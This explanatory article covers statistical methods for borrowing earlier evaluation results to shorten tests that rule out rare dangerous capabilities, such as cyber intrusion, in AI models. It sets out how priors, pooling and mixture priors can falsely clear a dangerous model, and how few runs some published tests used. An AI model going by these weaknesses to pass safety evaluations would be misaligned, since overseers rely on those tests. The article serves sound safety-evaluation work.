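# Using earlier evaluation results to shorten tests for rare dangerous capabilities in AI models

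## Why ruling out a rare capability takes hundreds of tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping to design a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes run these evaluations, often before a model's release. The evaluator gives the model a task and records whether the capability appears in its attempt. Each attempt is called a run, and a run in which the capability does not appear is a clean run.

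A model that succeeds at a task once in two hundred attempts will usually fail the first fifty. Those failures are therefore weak evidence that it can't do the task, whereas a single success proves that it can. Showing that a capability almost never appears takes hundreds or thousands of attempts without a success, and testers have to repeat them for each new version of the model.

Statisticians in clinical trials and software reliability have faced much the same problem and have developed ways to let earlier results replace part of a new test. One method, called borrowing, counts old results as evidence about the new version, at full or reduced weight. Another, covariate adjustment, uses old results only to make an estimate from new runs more precise. The number of runs these methods could save depends on how many a test needs without earlier results.

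An evaluator wants to show that a capability appears in fewer than 1% of a new model version's runs, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a dangerous model. The evaluator already has 300 clean runs (runs in which the capability did not appear) from the previous version. Without using those, the evaluator needs 299 clean runs of the new version.

### Clearance as a one-sided test

The capability rate is the probability that a model shows the capability in a run drawn from stated tasks under stated conditions. The model counts as dangerous if this rate is at or above the threshold, here 1%. Clearance is the decision that the rate is below the threshold.

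*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this decision as a one-sided hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming that the capability rate is at or above the threshold (the null hypothesis) and clears the model if the data justify rejecting that assumption.

In most scientific work, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect, and a researcher with too little data cannot reject it. An evaluator who started by assuming that a capability is absent could therefore keep that conclusion by testing very little. If the null hypothesis is instead that the capability is present, a small test cannot clear the model.

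A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis. Here that means clearing a model whose rate is at or above the threshold. This is a false clearance, and the 5% limit applies to it. A type II error is failing to clear a model whose rate is below the threshold. The test's power is the probability that it clears such a model.

### The zero-success rule

Suppose the evaluator will clear the model only if every run is clean. If the capability rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, so among dangerous models the one exactly at the threshold p₀ is the likeliest to pass by luck. Keeping false clearance within a limit α for every dangerous model therefore requires only

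(1 − p₀)^n ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p₀).

For a threshold p₀ of 1% and a 5% limit, ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀) is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the evaluator needs 299 clean runs. For a 0.1% threshold, the number is 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reaches the same two figures and traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the threshold, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀ for small p₀. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

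With fewer than 299 runs, even a perfect result does not permit clearance at these settings. A model exactly at the 1% threshold will produce ten clean runs in a row 90% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their exact tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities used too few runs for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Kaur, who works at a security vendor, compared eight public test suites with the rule. Seven have at least 299 items, enough for a 1% threshold, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small for a 0.1% threshold.

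The zero-success rule can also fail safe models. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 runs. The evaluator can clear safe models more often by allowing one or two successes, but then needs more runs to keep the false clearance rate at 5%.

| Successes allowed | Runs needed | Chance of clearance at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of clearance at a true rate of 0.1% |
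|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

Testing for several capabilities at once again raises the number of clean runs needed for each, since every test adds another chance of a false clearance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error limit by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, the limit for each test falls from 5% to 0.5%, and each test needs 528 clean runs instead of 299.

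These figures assume independent runs, but evaluators often repeat a task or use close variants of it. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group of related tasks and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 25 runs per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 299 runs carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. Kaur describes using this smaller number as a rough guide, but positive correlation certainly makes it more likely that a model with the capability will show it in none of the runs.

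Published results do not always include enough detail to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt. The card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader can estimate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response.

Even when a model fails every test, the result also applies only to the tasks and conditions tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that an evaluator who infers safety from these failures assumes that the model would also fail the real task and that the tests drew out its full ability. Repeating the same kind of test supports neither assumption.

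### Prior, likelihood and posterior

An evaluator can also use clean runs to update a belief about the capability rate, and most methods of borrowing earlier results start from this Bayesian view. The prior is a probability distribution over possible capability rates before the test. The likelihood is the probability of the test results at each possible rate. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, which is the updated distribution after the test.

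The usual prior for a rate is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). If n runs contain k successes, the likelihood is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). The product has the same form as the prior, with new exponents:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

Each success adds one to the first parameter, and each clean run adds one to the second. This is the Beta-binomial update.

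Under the flat prior Beta(1, 1), every rate is equally plausible. After n clean runs, the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that the rate is at or above the threshold p₀ is (1 − p₀)^(n+1). At a 1% threshold, 298 clean runs bring this probability below 5%, one fewer than the zero-success rule requires.

A more favourable prior lowers the number of clean runs needed. If the evaluator starts from Beta(1, 100), which has a mean of about 1%, 199 clean runs are enough. Each unit added to the prior's second parameter replaces one clean run, so using earlier results to raise that parameter shortens the test. The previous version's 300 clean runs turn a flat prior into Beta(1, 301), which puts the probability of a rate at or above 1% at 4.9%. If the evaluator used that distribution unchanged as the prior for the new version, the new version would pass without any new runs. That would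 be reasonable only if the two versions' runs were exchangeable, meaning that swapping their version labels would not change the evaluator's beliefs. Otherwise, the old runs should count for less than new ones.

A 5% posterior probability that a model is dangerous also doesn't guarantee that a dangerous model would be cleared at most 5% of the time. With the Beta(1, 100) prior and 199 clean runs, the posterior probability that the model is dangerous is just under 5%, but a model exactly at the threshold would produce 199 clean runs 13.5% of the time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a Bayesian bound describes a belief given the data and does not limit how often a procedure errs at any given true rate. The difference is easy to miss because the two numbers nearly coincide under a flat prior.

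Kaur uses a simpler Bayesian calculation with only two candidate rates, a dangerous one and a safer one half as large. Multiplying the odds of the dangerous rate against the safer one before the test by a likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. This ratio is the probability of the results at the dangerous rate divided by their probability at the safer rate. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 299 clean runs shift the odds toward the safer rate by a factor of about 4.5, and a tenfold shift takes 458 clean runs.

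The same calculation gives an alternative to the conventional 5%. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the starting odds are even, then the clean record has to shift the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 runs. An evaluator with good reason to start from better odds would need fewer.

### Stopping early

Evaluators can shorten some tests without old data by checking results as they arrive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt a classical method, the sequential probability ratio test, and report that it gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent.

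The method compares two rates, for example the 1% threshold and a safe rate of 0.1%. The evaluator keeps a score that starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because clean runs are slightly more probable at the safe rate. Each success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The evaluator clears the model when the score reaches 20. For a model at or above the threshold, the expected score never rises above 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, the 5% limit. The full test adds a lower boundary at which the evaluator stops and withholds clearance.

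With these settings, a model that never succeeds passes after 332 runs. That is 30% fewer than the fixed test of 473 runs, which allows one success, and 47% fewer than the 628-run test. Each success adds about 254 clean runs to the number a model needs to pass. If the evaluator sets no lower boundary, a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes after about 445 runs on average.

A sequential test saves almost no runs compared with the 299-run test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a lower bound that, for a single task and these settings, comes to an average of 298 runs when the true rate is zero. If a rule clears a model after N clean runs, a model exactly at the 1% threshold will also pass that way with probability 0.99^N, however often the evaluator checks the data. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 40% saving must therefore be relative to a larger fixed test that tolerates some successes. To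 judge whether borrowing from earlier results justifies its extra assumptions, an evaluator should compare it with a sequential test if some successes are tolerable, and with the 299-run test if none are.

Reported savings are larger on ordinary benchmarks, where the aim is to estimate a score. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues) recommends sequential testing for tasks such as ranking and selecting models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released a tool that stops testing when an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool cut planned runs on public benchmarks by 57% to 97%. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, reports those savings for a design with 200 tasks, each repeated ten times.

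Such savings do not carry over to ruling out a capability, because a precise estimate can still leave it unclear whether the success rate is below the threshold. After 100 runs with no successes, an evaluator who started with a flat prior can be 95% sure that the rate is below 2.9%, a narrow range that still includes 1%. The AISI tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, since a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

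### What runs cost and what evaluators already hold

Running a short question-and-answer task 299 times is cheap, but agentic tests, in which the model works by itself for hours with software tools, are expensive. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

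At those prices, 299 runs would cost between about $50,000 and $128,000, and 2,995 runs between about $500,000 and $1.3 million. A large developer can afford the smaller sums once, but testing ten capabilities with 528 runs each would cost almost $900,000 for every new version, even at the lower price. Actual costs could be higher, because the medians describe successful runs, and a model that lacks the capability may use up its whole allowance before it fails.

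Evaluators in practice make far fewer runs. Mathur reports 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 completed runs by GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. These were enough to show that the capability was present. But if a model had failed all 12 runs, the evaluator could have ruled out only success rates above 22% at the 5% limit.

Splitting a long task into stages can give more information from a small number of runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues re-examine a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues divided a task into four milestones and started two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models ten times each from a prepared position at every milestone. Both models failed all forty of their runs, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. The bound is this low because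 it is the product of four small probabilities. It can mislead if the model finds a route around a milestone, or if the prepared positions differ from those the model would reach on its own. Højmark and colleagues, also writing in 2024, reported that milestone estimates can understate how often models complete the full task.

An established evaluator's archive tends to cover many models with a few runs each. AISI has results for models going back to November 2022 on its capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find a hidden string by exploiting a security weakness. On the easier tasks, it averages ten runs for older models and five for newer ones. In another exercise, AISI made 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, or about nine for each model on each network. An archive with 300 clean runs from a single version would be unusual.

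Earlier results also come from tests run under different conditions. AISI ran the easier capture-the-flag tasks with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the harder ones with up to 50 million. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and can solve tasks that no model had solved before. A model's failure to show a capability under a small budget is therefore only weak evidence that it would fail under a larger one.

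Even two versions of one model can differ in the capability under test. After AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model). The newer checkpoint did better on cyber tasks, and AISI reported that it was the first to complete both simulated networks then in use. The earlier checkpoint's failures were therefore poor evidence of what the newer one could do.

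## What it means for two versions' results to be exchangeable

Whether an old version's runs count as evidence about a new one depends on a judgement statisticians call exchangeability. An evaluator can make this judgement about single runs, about the capability rates of whole versions, or about how versions perform on tasks of a given kind. Methods for using old results differ in which of these judgements they require.

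### The definition and de Finetti's theorem

A set of runs is exchangeable if reordering the runs doesn't change the probability of any pattern of outcomes. If three exchangeable runs contain one success, that success is equally likely to be first, second or third. The evaluator can therefore ignore the order and count the successes.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this judgement has a surprising consequence. Suppose the evaluator would regard the runs as exchangeable however many there were. The evaluator's beliefs must then match a two-step process, which first draws an unknown capability rate p from some probability distribution F and then makes independent runs that each succeed with probability p. The probability of any particular sequence of n runs with k successes is

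∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dF(p).

Here F is the prior and the expression before it is the likelihood, so the theorem justifies the Bayesian updating described earlier. It does not determine which prior to use. It can also fail for a finite set of runs. For example, if exactly one of two runs must succeed and each is equally likely to be the one, they are exchangeable, but no prior over success rates reproduces that belief.

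Exchangeable runs are usually not independent. Under a flat prior, the first run has a 1/2 chance of being clean, but after 300 clean runs the next has a 301/302 chance. Earlier runs are informative only because of this dependence. If the evaluator already knew the rate, the runs would be independent and earlier results would add nothing.

Runs can have the same chance of success without being exchangeable. Suppose an evaluator makes two runs on one randomly chosen task and a third run on another. Before the test, all three have the same probability of success. But the two runs on the same task are more likely to give the same result, so swapping one of them with the third changes the probabilities of the combined results.

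Exchangeability also differs from similarity. Versions with capability rates of 0.9% and 1.1% are similar, but only one is below the 1% threshold. Exchangeable versions can have very different rates, as long as the evaluator has no reason to expect any particular one to be higher. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) gives the example of two past trials of a device that found adverse event rates of 5% and 7%. A future trial is exchangeable with them if nothing indicates whether its rate will be below, between or above those two.

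### What each method assumes

In the FDA's standard approach to using earlier trials, patients are exchangeable within a trial but not across trials. The trials' success rates are also exchangeable, although they may differ. Old trials therefore provide some information about the new one, but less than if all the patients had been in a single trial. The same approach works for AI models, with runs in place of patients and versions in place of trials.

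Evaluators could also compare runs only on tasks of the same kind. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that add outside patients to a clinical trial's control group. Many of these methods assume that patients with the same measured characteristics have the same average outcome in the trial and in the outside data. The review distinguishes covariate shift, where the two sources contain different kinds of patients, from outcome drift, where comparable patients still have different outcomes. Reweighting the outside patients corrects covariate shift but not outcome drift.

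For AI evaluations, covariate shift would be a change in the mix of tasks, and outcome drift would be a change in how often the model succeeds at the same task. An increase in capability is outcome drift, so matching old and new tasks cannot correct for it.

| Use of old results | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|
| None: test on fresh runs only | Runs of the new version are exchangeable |
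| Count old runs at full weight | All runs are exchangeable, whichever version made them |
| Hierarchical model, which lets rates differ between versions | Runs are exchangeable within each version, and so are the versions' rates |
| Reweight old runs to match the new mix of tasks | Both versions succeed equally often on tasks with the same features |
| Covariate adjustment | Runs of the new version are exchangeable |

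*Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes exchangeability given covariates as the central assumption of any borrowing procedure. Covariate adjustment doesn't need this assumption because it uses the old results only to help predict outcomes, and the estimate itself comes from new data. According to Zhu and colleagues, a randomised trial that uses old data in this way keeps its type I error control even if the predictions are poor. If the relation between task features and outcomes has changed, covariate adjustment can lose efficiency but remains valid.

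### Repeated attempts at the same task

All five methods assume that runs within a version are exchangeable, but this assumption often fails when an evaluator repeats tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, shows how much tasks can differ. In one setting, the model Sol attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. It passed every attempt on eight tasks and none on five. The chance that two attempts at the same task both passed was 44%. If all tasks were equally hard, that would imply a pass rate of about 66% per attempt, and Sol would have passed all eight attempts on only about one task.

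Runs on the same task can still be exchangeable. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) models repeated answers to a question as independent once that question's success probability is known. This is de Finetti's two-step process applied to each question separately. *Bank-World* also requires the model's configuration to stay fixed across attempts.

Kaur's divisor for related runs, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is known in statistics as the design effect. It is the variance of an average over m runs on one task, divided by the variance that m independent runs would give. The within-task correlation ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks with a correlation of 0.3 have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. If the old version's 300 clean runs came from such a test, they provide only as much information as about 300 / 3.7 ≈ 81 independent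 runs.

A correlation of 0.3 is low for agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. At 0.77, the 300 runs would give about as much information as 38 independent runs.

Each further repeat of a task adds less information, because one task can never provide more than 1/ρ independent runs would. With a correlation of 0.3, 30 tasks are worth at most 100 independent runs, however often the evaluator repeats them. Matching 299 independent runs would take 21 runs on each of 100 tasks, or one run on each of 299 unrelated tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise recommend spending a fixed budget on as many tasks as possible before repeating any.

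These correlations come from benchmarks on which models often succeed, but rare outcomes can cluster too. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), rare errors were spread fairly evenly over question details such as names and locations, but were concentrated at a few values of other parameters. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time on one task in 30 and never on the rest. Its overall success rate is 1%, and its within-task correlation is about 0.29. If an evaluator draws 30 tasks at random from a large pool of such tasks and runs each ten times, the model will have no successes in the 300 runs 37% of the time. If the 300 runs were independent, this would happen 4.9% of the time.

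The design effect matters here because the 30 tasks are a sample from a larger population. If the evaluator cares only about those 30 tasks, and one of them is the task the model can sometimes do, the chance of 300 clean runs is 2.8%. For a fixed set of tasks with equal numbers of runs, differences between tasks never raise the chance of a clean record above the figure for independent runs. But evaluators usually want to rule out a capability beyond those 30 tasks.

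When every task has a score of zero, the evaluator also can't estimate the correlation from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the usual correction for repeated questions, which is to compute standard errors from the average score on each question, but here that gives a standard error of zero. The evaluator has to take the correlation from other tasks or other models, where it may be different. On GAIA's hardest level, Mustahsan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.63 for its successor GPT-5.

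### Successive versions of a model

Exchangeability between versions is harder to defend, because versions come in an order and developers usually build each one to be more capable than the last. If the rates of five versions were exchangeable, the newest would have a one in five chance of having the highest rate. Few evaluators would put the chance that low for a developer's newest flagship model. On GAIA's hardest level, success rose from 6.6% with GPT-4o to 44.2% with GPT-5, and it rose by more than 30 percentage points on each of the two easier levels.

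Under a practical test in the FDA's guidance, clinicians should not be able to predict the direction of a difference between the new trial and any earlier one. Successive AI models usually fail this test because the evaluator can guess which will be more capable. This is true even when the newer version is less capable than its predecessor, as a smaller, cheaper one might be.

Pooling makes false clearance more likely when capability is rising. An old version that succeeds in 0.2% of runs has a 55% chance of producing 300 clean runs. If the new version is five times as likely to succeed, it is already at the 1% threshold, but the old results don't reflect that increase.

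An evaluator could instead assume that the changes from one version to the next are exchangeable, even though the rates are not. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) studies an assumption of this kind for software products built on language models. To learn from past changes whether a change's effect on an offline test predicts its effect on users, a company has to assume that past and future changes come from the same population. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper.

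The assumption can also stop being true without anyone noticing. A company that releases changes based only on test results no longer sees how those changes affect users, so Schultzberg recommends running live experiments on a random sample of the changes. Similarly, an evaluator who cleared new versions based only on old results would need to test some versions in full to check whether the assumption still held.

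### Allowing for a trend in capability

If the evaluator can measure what makes later versions more capable, the versions may be exchangeable after an adjustment for it. This is conditional exchangeability. A simple model for the capability rate p of version v is

log(p_v / (1 − p_v)) = α + βx_v + u_v.

The left side is the log-odds of success. The measure x_v could be a score on general benchmarks or the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The slope β is how fast the capability grows with x_v, and u_v is the part the trend doesn't explain. Versions are conditionally exchangeable if the evaluator, knowing every x_v, has no reason to expect the new version's u_v to be higher or lower than the others'.

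Clean runs on an old version are less useful when success rates rise between versions. If the odds of success double, the old version's rate has to be below about 0.5% for the new one's to be below 1%, and showing that takes about 600 clean runs instead of 299. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the odds of success on GAIA's hardest level rose by a factor of 11. With an increase that large, the old version would need about 3,300 clean runs. Testing the new version directly would take less work, unless the old runs already existed.

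These figures assume that the evaluator knows the slope. The evaluator can't estimate it from an archive of clean runs, because a flat trend and a steep one both fit a series of zeros if the starting rate is low enough. Easier tasks, on which models succeed, could provide an estimate, but the evaluator would then have to assume that success on the dangerous tasks grows at the same pace.

The trend also has to hold beyond the range of the archived data. Methods that adjust for covariates generally need the two sources' covariate values to overlap, and Zhu and colleagues list this among their formal assumptions. But a new flagship model often has a higher benchmark score, or more training compute, than any version in the archive. Its rate can then be predicted only by extending the trend line, and the prediction would be wrong if the capability appeared suddenly at some level of general ability.

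Even if the trend is correct, the unexplained part u_v could be large. A developer might train a version specifically on computer security and raise its hacking ability much more than its general score. The evaluator can learn how far versions typically depart from the trend only by testing more versions, not by adding runs. Zhu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in clinical trials, where two datasets give very little information about the spread between datasets, however many patients each contains.

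### The medical-device precedent

Successive generations of a medical device are probably the closest established parallel to successive AI models. In its 2010 guidance, the FDA accepts that results from earlier generations can sometimes justify a smaller or shorter trial of a new one. It reasons that devices usually work by a physical mechanism with local effects, so earlier results can predict a new generation's effects when the modifications are minor.

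The guidance asks three groups of experts to agree before trials count as exchangeable:

- Clinicians should be satisfied that the earlier trials were similar in design and execution, and should see no reason to expect a difference in a particular direction.
- Engineers should be satisfied that changes in design or manufacturing will not significantly alter the device's expected performance on the outcome in question.
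- Statisticians should agree on a model, which may include adjustments that remove predictable differences between trials.

The engineers' condition is the hardest to carry over to AI. An engineer can often work out how a thicker wire or a new coating will affect an implant, but further training can change many of a model's abilities at once, and developers discover most of those changes by testing. The condition is easiest to meet when only something around the model changes, such as the user interface.

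The FDA prefers that analysts adjust for differences between old and new trials using data on individual patients rather than published averages. An analyst who has only averages must assume that a characteristic such as age affects outcomes equally in the old and new trials, and cannot test that assumption. AI evaluators who keep results for every task can check whether the same task features predict success in both versions, if both versions sometimes succeed. They can't do this for training compute, because it has only one value per version.

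The FDA also asks companies to decide before the new trial begins which earlier data they will use and how. Companies should include unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones. An evaluator who pooled only the versions that showed no dangerous capability would break that rule. The guidance also recommends collecting a minimum amount of data in the new trial, enough to check the statistical model's assumptions and whether the earlier information was appropriate.

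Finally, the FDA recommends that the probability of success before the new trial be lower than the probability the trial has to reach. The previous version's 300 clean runs, counted at full weight, would clear the new version before it had been run at all, so the evaluator would have to discount them to meet the FDA's standard.

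## Turning earlier results into a prior

*From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the most common priors that give old results less weight than new ones. In some, the analyst chooses the discount. In others, the discount depends on how much studies tend to differ, or on how well the old data agree with the new, which is called dynamic borrowing.

Suppose the evaluator starts from a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and clears the new version once there is at least a 95% posterior probability that its capability rate is below 1%. Without earlier results, this takes 298 clean runs.

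### Full pooling and the power prior

Full pooling uses the old version's posterior, here Beta(1, 301), as the prior for the new version. That prior already meets the 95% requirement, so the evaluator needs no new runs.

The power prior discounts the old results by raising their likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior for the new version ∝ (likelihood of the old results)^a₀ × starting prior.

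A weight of 0 ignores the old results, and a weight of 1 is full pooling. If the old version had k₀ successes in n₀ runs, a flat starting prior becomes

Beta(1 + a₀k₀, 1 + a₀(n₀ − k₀)).

Each old run therefore counts as a fraction a₀ of a new one. With a weight of 0.5, the 300 clean runs count as 150, the prior is Beta(1, 151), and the new version needs 148 clean runs. With a weight of 0.25, it needs 223.

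The effective sample size of the borrowed results is the number of fresh runs that would provide the same information. For a power prior, it is a₀n₀, or 150 runs at a weight of 0.5. According to Chen and colleagues, regulators may limit the effective sample size a trial can borrow, even when the old and new patients are comparable.

This calculation holds only if the old runs are independent. If they came from repeated attempts at a few tasks and provided only as much information as 81 independent runs, a weight of 0.5 would reduce that to the equivalent of about 40. The new version would then need 257 clean runs.

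A fixed weight also does not change with the results of the fresh runs. If the new version succeeds once, the evaluator needs 322 fresh runs instead of 148, but the old runs still count as 150 clean runs.

The evaluator can instead treat a₀ as unknown and give it its own prior, which produces the normalized power prior. For each possible weight, the evaluator has to divide the discounted prior by a constant that makes its total probability 1. Chen and colleagues warn that without this step, a prior on a₀ that was meant to be neutral may favour some weights over others. Most statistical models require numerical methods to find the constant, but here it is 1 / (1 + 300a₀).

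If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, the new version needs about 145 clean runs, almost the same as with a fixed weight of 0.5. After those runs, the average weight has risen only to 0.61. The runs provide little evidence about the right weight, because 145 clean runs in a row are only 1.3 times as probable at a weight of 1 as at a weight of 0.5.

### Hierarchical models and the commensurate prior

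A hierarchical model gives each version its own capability rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. If θ_v is the log-odds of success for version v, the usual model is

θ_v ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

The average μ and the spread τ are both unknown. If τ is zero, all versions have the same rate and the model is equivalent to full pooling. If τ is very large, old versions provide almost no information about a new one.

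An evaluator can fit this model to the old versions and use it to predict the log-odds of the next. That prediction is the meta-analytic-predictive prior, or MAP prior:

prior for θ_new = ∫∫ Normal(θ_new; μ, τ²) p(μ, τ | old results) dμ dτ.

The prior averages over every combination of μ and τ, giving more weight to those that fit the old results better. Chen and colleagues point out that an analyst can write it down in full before seeing any new data, which makes it useful for submissions to regulators.

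A rough formula shows how strongly τ affects borrowing. If the log-odds are approximately normal and the evaluator knows nothing else about μ, then n₀ runs of one old version have an effective sample size of about

n₀ / (1 + 2n₀p(1 − p)τ²),

where p is the rate around which the evaluator needs precision, here 1%. The factor of 2 appears because the old and new versions can both depart from the average.

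| Spread τ | Typical ratio between two versions' odds of success | Effective sample size of 300 old runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 283 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 121 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 43 |
| 2 | 17 | 12 |

Adding runs to the old version cannot make up for a large spread. At τ = 1, even an unlimited number of old runs would provide only as much information as about 50 new ones.

The commensurate prior models the difference between old and new directly. It centres the new version's log-odds on the old version's:

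θ_new ~ Normal(θ_old, 1/κ).

A large κ means the two versions are probably close, so the old results count for more. With one old version, this is the same as the hierarchical model with 1/κ = 2τ², provided the evaluator knows nothing else about μ.

Analysts often give κ a prior with two parts, one for strong borrowing and one for weak. In the software that Chen and colleagues use, the strong part is concentrated near κ = 200 and the weak part is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 3. By the same approximation, 300 old runs would count as about 296 under the strong part and at most about 150 under the weak part. Chen and colleagues describe these settings as general recommendations that analysts should check for each problem.

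### Why a few versions cannot reveal the spread

The evaluator could estimate τ from the differences between old versions, but two versions give only one difference, which could be small by chance even if versions usually vary a lot.

Suppose the evaluator knew each old version's log-odds exactly and calculated their standard deviation. A 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0.45 to 32 times that standard deviation with two versions, from 0.52 to 6.3 times with three, and from 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten.

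Clean runs provide even less information about τ, because we cannot use them to tell a tiny spread from an enormous one. Two versions that each succeed in 0.1% of runs have a 55% chance of both producing 300 clean runs. Two versions with success rates of 0.2% and 0.0002% have about the same chance, although their odds of success differ by a factor of 1,000.

The prior on τ therefore largely determines how much the evaluator borrows. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. With a scale of 0.1, it gives a 95% probability that τ is below 0.2, in which case 300 old runs count as at least 240. With a scale of 1, the median τ is 0.67, and at that value the same runs count as about 80. Chen and colleagues advise analysts to give this scale the most attention because it controls most of the borrowing.

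Results on easier tasks could provide evidence about τ, as they could about the trend, but only if dangerous capabilities vary between versions about as much as ordinary ones do.

### The robust mixture prior

The robust mixture prior combines two possibilities: that the old results are relevant to the new version and that they are not. It is a weighted average of an informative prior based on the old results and a vague prior that ignores them:

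prior = w × informative prior + (1 − w) × vague prior.

Statisticians call the mixture a robust MAP prior if its informative part is a MAP prior. With a single old version, the evaluator can use Beta(1, 301) as the informative part and Beta(1, 1) as the vague part, weighted equally (w = 0.5).

New data change the weights as well as the two parts. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, write the rule in terms of odds:

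new odds on the informative part = old odds × (probability of the new data under the informative part / probability of the new data under the vague part).

The weight on the informative part of the mixture rises if the new data resemble the old and falls if they conflict, so that the posterior then depends mostly on the new data. This makes the mixture attractive to an evaluator who suspects that a new version may have gained a capability. With equal initial weights, however, the evaluator needs only 40 clean runs to clear the new version.

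| Fresh clean runs | Weight on the old results | Probability that the rate is 1% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 40 | 0.97 | 4.9% |

### Why clean runs raise the weight on old results

Forty runs without a success are weak evidence against a success rate of 1%. A model with that rate would fail all forty 67% of the time, so the result is only 1.5 times as likely from a model that never succeeds. After these runs, an evaluator who had ignored the earlier results and started from a flat prior would still assign a 66% probability to the rate being at least 1%.

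The mixture gives a very different answer because its weights depend on how probable the 40 clean runs are under each prior. Their average probability is 301/341, or 88%, under Beta(1, 301) and 1/41, or 2.4%, under the flat prior. The ratio is about 36, so the odds on the prior based on the old results rise from 1:1 to 36:1, which is a weight of 0.97.

The flat prior does so badly because it treats all rates between 0 and 100% as equally likely. It puts 90% of its probability on rates above 10%, at which 40 clean runs would be very unlikely. The fresh runs rule out most of those high rates, so the mixture gives more weight to the old results. But the fresh runs provide little evidence about whether the rate had risen to 1%, which is what the evaluator wanted to know.

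Once the old results have almost all the weight, they settle the matter. Under the informative part, the probability that the rate is at or above 1% has fallen to 3.2%. Under the vague part it is still 66%, but this part now has a weight of only 0.027. The weighted average is

0.973 × 3.2% + 0.027 × 66% = 4.9%.

The mixture in effect replaces 258 of the 298 clean runs the evaluator would otherwise need, leaving 40. A model exactly at the threshold would produce 40 clean runs, and so be cleared, about two times in three.

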